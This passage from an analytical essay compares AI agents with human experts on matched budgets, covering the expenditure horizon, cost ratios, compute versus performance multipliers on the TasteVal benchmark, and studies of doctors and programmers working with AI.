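| Cost saving | Most that a buyer saves by using the agent first | $2,390, after spending $1,609 on the agent |

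Whether AI or humans score higher on the same budget depends on the size of that budget, as it did in RE-Bench and PaperBench. METR considers one budget enough to compare agents whose scores stop rising early. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that unless budgets are disclosed and matched, nobody can tell whether a better result comes from a better method or from higher spending.

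Human-equivalent time is s_H⁻¹(s_A(x)), the human spending needed to match an agent given x dollars, divided by the person's hourly rate. At $150 an hour, matching $1,000 of agent spending takes $3,161 of human work, or 21 hours. Matching $10,000 takes $5,000, or 33 hours, so ten times the agent spending adds only 12 hours.

A pass-or-fail test gives a much rougher answer. At equal cost, the agent beats a person who works for 8 hours ($1,200) and loses to one who works for 40 ($6,000), so two such tests would show only that the agent's limit is somewhere in between. Using the person's whole curve gives more information per agent run, but it requires measuring that curve first. METR's *Expenditure Horizon* (2026) adds that converting dollars into hours is awkward when much of the money pays for experiments.

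The cost ratio at score s is s_H⁻¹(s)/s_A⁻¹(s), the person's cost of reaching s divided by the agent's. A 1% gain costs $2,500 with the person and $693 with the agent, a ratio of 3.6. The ratio is close to 5 for very small gains and 1.6 for a gain of 1.9%. It would be the same at every score only if multiplying all the costs on one curve by the same number produced the other curve.

### Where to stop the agent

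The cost saving is the largest value of s_H⁻¹(s_A(x)) − x, which here is 5,000(1 − e^(−x/1,000)) − x. This difference peaks where 5e^(−x/1,000) = 1, at x = 1,000 × ln 5, or $1,609. At that point the agent has gained 1.6%, and the next dollar buys equal progress whether it is spent on the agent or the human.

Suppose a buyer wants a 4% gain, for which a person working alone charges $10,000. If the agent does the first 1.6% for $1,609 and a person does the other 2.4% for $6,000, the total is $7,609. If the buyer instead runs the agent up to its expenditure horizon of $4,965, the person still needs $5,035 to finish, and the total is $10,000. The expenditure horizon is therefore the budget at which using the agent no longer saves any money, so a buyer should stop the agent well before it. This assumes that a person makes progress at the same rate after the agent's work as before it.

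The measures also respond very differently to changes in the example.

| Change | Expenditure horizon | Largest saving | Cost ratio for a 1% gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4,965 | $2,390 | 3.6 |
| Agent costs a tenth as much | $5,000 | $4,510 | 36 |
| Agent's limit is 4%, with the same initial pace | $9,930 | $4,780 | 4.3 |
| Agent's work needs $500 of review | $4,940 | $1,890 | 2.1 |
| Person charges $1,000 per 1% | $1,590 | $310 | 1.4 |

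The expenditure horizon depends mainly on the agent's limit and the person's price. A tenfold cut in the agent's price or $500 of review hardly changes it, though both matter a great deal to a buyer. METR prefers the horizon because it is easier to explain and estimate, while acknowledging that the saving reflects an agent's economic value somewhat better. That preference seems reasonable for tracking what agents can do, but the saving is more useful to an employer. The saving is also more sensitive to the person's price. When the person charges $1,000 instead of $2,500, the horizon falls by about two thirds and the saving by almost seven eighths.

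### Choosing what to match

| Question | What to match | Case | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who finishes first? | Elapsed time | PaperBench, where people worked part-time over weeks and o1 ran without a break | It leaves out cost and the number of copies |
| What should an employer buy? | Money, including review | GDPval, where review and redoing shrink GPT-5's speed-up from 90 times to 1.12 | Wages vary, and reviewers miss errors |
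| Who is more able per try? | Attempts | ARC-AGI-2, with two guesses for each side | One attempt can contain very different amounts of work |
| How hard a task can a model do? | Human task time | METR's time horizon | Readers may take it for the agent's running time or ignore the cost |
| What could a large actor achieve? | Many copies, with limits on computing and checking | RE-Bench, where an agent's score is the best of many short runs | Copies may find the same things, and somebody has to pick the best result |

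The time limit can also determine which of two AI systems scores higher. In *ScienceIDE* (2026), a benchmark built from scientific software, OpenAI's Astra had solved 49.6% of tasks after ten minutes and Anthropic's Fable 25.9%. Fable overtook Astra after about 31 minutes. These figures come from one-hour runs, so Fable might have worked differently if given a ten-minute limit. Astra took 9.4 minutes per task on average, so its score probably levelled off because it had already submitted most of its answers.

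Someone with an hour to spare would still need to compare prices. Fable solved 67.1% of tasks at an estimated $7.90 per task attempted, and Astra solved 63.1% at $3.56. Each solved task therefore cost about $11.80 with Fable and $5.60 with Astra. Choosing Fable over Astra cost about $109 for each additional task solved.

When both sides get one attempt, success rates near 100% can look similar even when reliability differs greatly. If a person succeeds 99% of the time and an agent 90%, the gap is only 9 percentage points, but the agent fails ten times as often. METR suggests −log₁₀(1 − p) as an alternative score, where p is the probability of success. The agent then scores 1 and the person 2, with each additional point meaning one-tenth as many failures. This scale suits work in which failures have serious consequences, but it would exaggerate the difference where a failed attempt matters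 little.

Measuring tasks by how long they take humans assumes that different kinds of difficulty fit on one scale. The forum essay *The “Length” of “Horizons”* questions this, using the discovery of the laws of electromagnetism as an example. Two tasks might each take a person a week, one because it has many routine steps and the other because it needs an unusual idea. An agent could easily finish the first but never the second. GPT-5's all-or-nothing results on many METR tasks of similar length fit this concern. The time horizon still summarises performance on METR's tasks, but it is a weak guide to performance on new kinds of task.

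A large actor may be able to pay for more copies than it can put to use. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that research depends on whichever is scarcer, the workers or the means to divide, coordinate and combine their work. The capacity to check results can be just as scarce. If 1,000 copies each deliver a result after half an hour and a single expert needs an hour to check each one, the checking takes 25 working weeks. Programming contests avoid this limit because a program checks the results automatically, which is one reason why findings from them may not carry over to other research.

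More processors also don't replace a longer run. A longer run lets a participant learn from more rounds of results, whereas extra processors only allow more experiments in each round. *TasteVal*, which tests how well AI systems choose research experiments, gives each participant one processor and allows one experiment at a time. So halving the time a researcher needs on one processor is different from halving the number of processors.

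### When agents lead at every budget

The expenditure horizon exists only if the person eventually overtakes the agent. Suppose the hypothetical agent kept gaining 1% for every $500 instead of leveling off. It would lead at every budget, so the curves would never cross, and it would pass every pass-or-fail test at equal cost. The cost saving would also have no maximum, because each dollar spent on the agent would replace $5 of human work, saving $4.

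The cost ratio still works in this case and is 5 at every score. Human-equivalent time also remains defined, but only because the person in the example keeps improving. If people could never get beyond 3%, the agent would reach their limit for $1,500, and neither measure would be defined for its progress after that.

*TasteVal* shows that this problem already occurs on some tasks. Its eight tasks cover work such as choosing training data and fine-tuning models. The participant, a person or a model, designs experiments and interprets their results, while a separate agent running Claude Opus 4.8 writes the code. Each run gets at most 40 hours of processor time and 120 hours of elapsed time. An average run by Claude Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a person paid $119 an hour. Jaffe and Sherburn, who built the benchmark, plot score against cost for four of the tasks, and on all four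 Opus 5.5 did better than people for less money. They conclude that the model's expenditure horizon is not well defined within the budgets they observed.

This comparison favored the humans, because their score on each task is the highest achieved by any of the experts who tried it, three on average. Paying three experts would cost about $27,400, nearly 100 times as much as one run of Opus 5.5. But the tasks can be scored quickly and reliably, which suits agents, so Opus 5.5's lead may not extend to research where results take weeks to judge.

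*TasteVal* reports two measures of the same runs. The compute multiplier is the number of processor hours an expert needs to reach a given score, divided by the number a model needs. If an expert needs 40 processor hours and a model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. The performance multiplier compares final scores on a scale where a deliberately weak solution gets 0 and the best expert gets 1.

| Model | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
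|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 1.01 |

Opus 5.5 appears more than twice as good as the experts on one measure and 14% better on the other. Both can be true because a large difference in efficiency produces only a small difference in score near the top of a flattening curve. For example, the invented agent gains 1.73% with a budget of $2,000, and it would gain 1.96%, or about 14% more, if it cost half as much.

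The choice of comparison also changes the measured rate of progress. The compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, while the performance multiplier has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023. The compute multiplier is the one to use for estimating how much computing a better researcher would save, but anyone who cares how good the final result is needs the performance multiplier and should expect much slower progress.

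Once a model beats the best expert, the compute multiplier depends only on how quickly the model reached the expert's score, so later gains don't change it. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the newest models with Opus 5.0 and convert the result into human units, using models they can compare with both Opus 5.0 and the experts. This extends the scale beyond the best expert's score, but it assumes that the ratio between Opus 5.0 and the experts is the same at every score. The 2.30 figure for Opus 5.5 depends partly on that conversion and has a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. A direct comparison in dollars would avoid the conversion, but it would work only up to the best score people reached.

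Measures that need no human baseline avoid the problem. METR suggests reporting an agent's cost per 1% gain, or its score after subtracting the value of the money spent. A buyer who values each 1% at $2,500 would do best to stop the original invented agent at $1,609, where its 1.6% gain minus 0.64% for the cost leaves 0.96%. That buyer can use such a figure to rank agents, but not to decide whether to hire a person.

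### People who work with agents

Every measure so far treats the person and the agent as alternatives, although many people now use agents in their work. METR describes a third score curve, for a person assisted by an agent. If people used agents only where the agents helped, this curve would never fall below the other two. But METR cites a 2025 study by Becker and colleagues as evidence that assisted people can do worse than people alone.

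In a METR survey of 349 technical workers, published in May 2026, the median estimate was that AI tools made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR gives reasons to doubt the size of this effect, and people may find it hard to judge what they would have done without the tools.

Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, propose a stricter test, under which an organisation should keep a mixed workflow only if it beats both the person alone and the AI system alone. They reanalysed 8,723 readings in six settings from two studies of doctors reading chest X-rays and images of possible melanoma, a skin cancer. Each reading gave a probability p of disease and scored 1 − (p − y)², where y is 1 if the disease was present and 0 if it wasn't.

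In all six settings, doctors scored higher with AI help than without it, though in two of them the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. The AI model alone scored higher still in every setting. With basic AI support on the melanoma images, doctors gained 0.084, which closed about 80% of the gap and left them 0.021 behind the model. In one of the X-ray settings, they closed only about 14% of the gap. Comparing only assisted and unassisted doctors would have favored the mixed workflow each time, even though the model alone produced better probabilities. These were reader studies, however, and a hospital also needs someone to examine patients and take responsibility for decisions.

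Programming tasks produced the opposite pattern. *CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 experienced programmers and five AI models. The agents alone passed 0.67% of the tasks, people alone 18.89%, and people with agents 31.11%. Choosing the better of two separate attempts would have passed at most 19.6%, even if the person and the agent had never solved the same task and somebody always picked the right answer. Working together must therefore have produced solutions that neither found alone.

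We can infer little about ordinary programming from the size of that gain, because Luo and colleagues built the tasks to require cooperation. They kept a type of task only if a standard model solved at most 5% of its versions and each leading model at most 10%. They also added repetitive work that would slow down people without AI help. The result still shows that an agent with a success rate near zero can be a valuable assistant.

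The medical model scored higher than the doctors, and the two together scored in between. The coding agents scored far lower than the programmers, yet agents and programmers working together did better than either alone. The separate scores would not have predicted either result. The combined score depends on whether each side can supply what the other lacks, and whether the person can recognise when the AI system is right. A doctor who overrules a correct model lowers the score, while a programmer who clarifies a vague request may let the agent do work it couldn't start alone.

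Passing tasks between people and AI also differs from having them work together. METR points out that the cost-of-pass calculations and GDPval's formulas both combine people and models by a fixed rule. The $7,609 split in the invented example does too. None of these calculations accounts for a person correcting an agent halfway through, or an agent suggesting an approach that the person then improves.

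In some comparisons of people with agents, the people use AI too. *TasteVal*'s experts used Opus 4.8 to write and run their code, but they weren't allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret results. Their scores therefore show what experts can do with an AI programmer but no AI adviser. The study doesn't test how an expert would do if they could also discuss the next experiment with Opus 5.5. They might do better than either would separately, or they might do worse by rejecting the model's better ideas.

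An organisation that uses a mixed workflow sees only that workflow's results. To learn whether to keep it, the organisation has to redo some tasks with a person alone and some with an agent alone. Khosravi and Huo derive how to divide a fixed budget between these repeats. The chance of repeating a task should be higher when its result is hard to predict and when the comparison is close. The chance should fall with the square root of the repeat's cost, so a repeat that costs four times as much should happen half as often.

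The simulations tested the rule in cases where the mixed workflow really was better than both alternatives. When one comparison was much harder to settle than the other, the rule established that the mixed workflow was better than both in 77% of trials, compared with 65% for a standard method that ignores how close each comparison is. When both comparisons were equally hard, the standard method did better, at 44% to 39%. The rule also needs a small set of tasks done all three ways beforehand, in addition to the budget for repeats.
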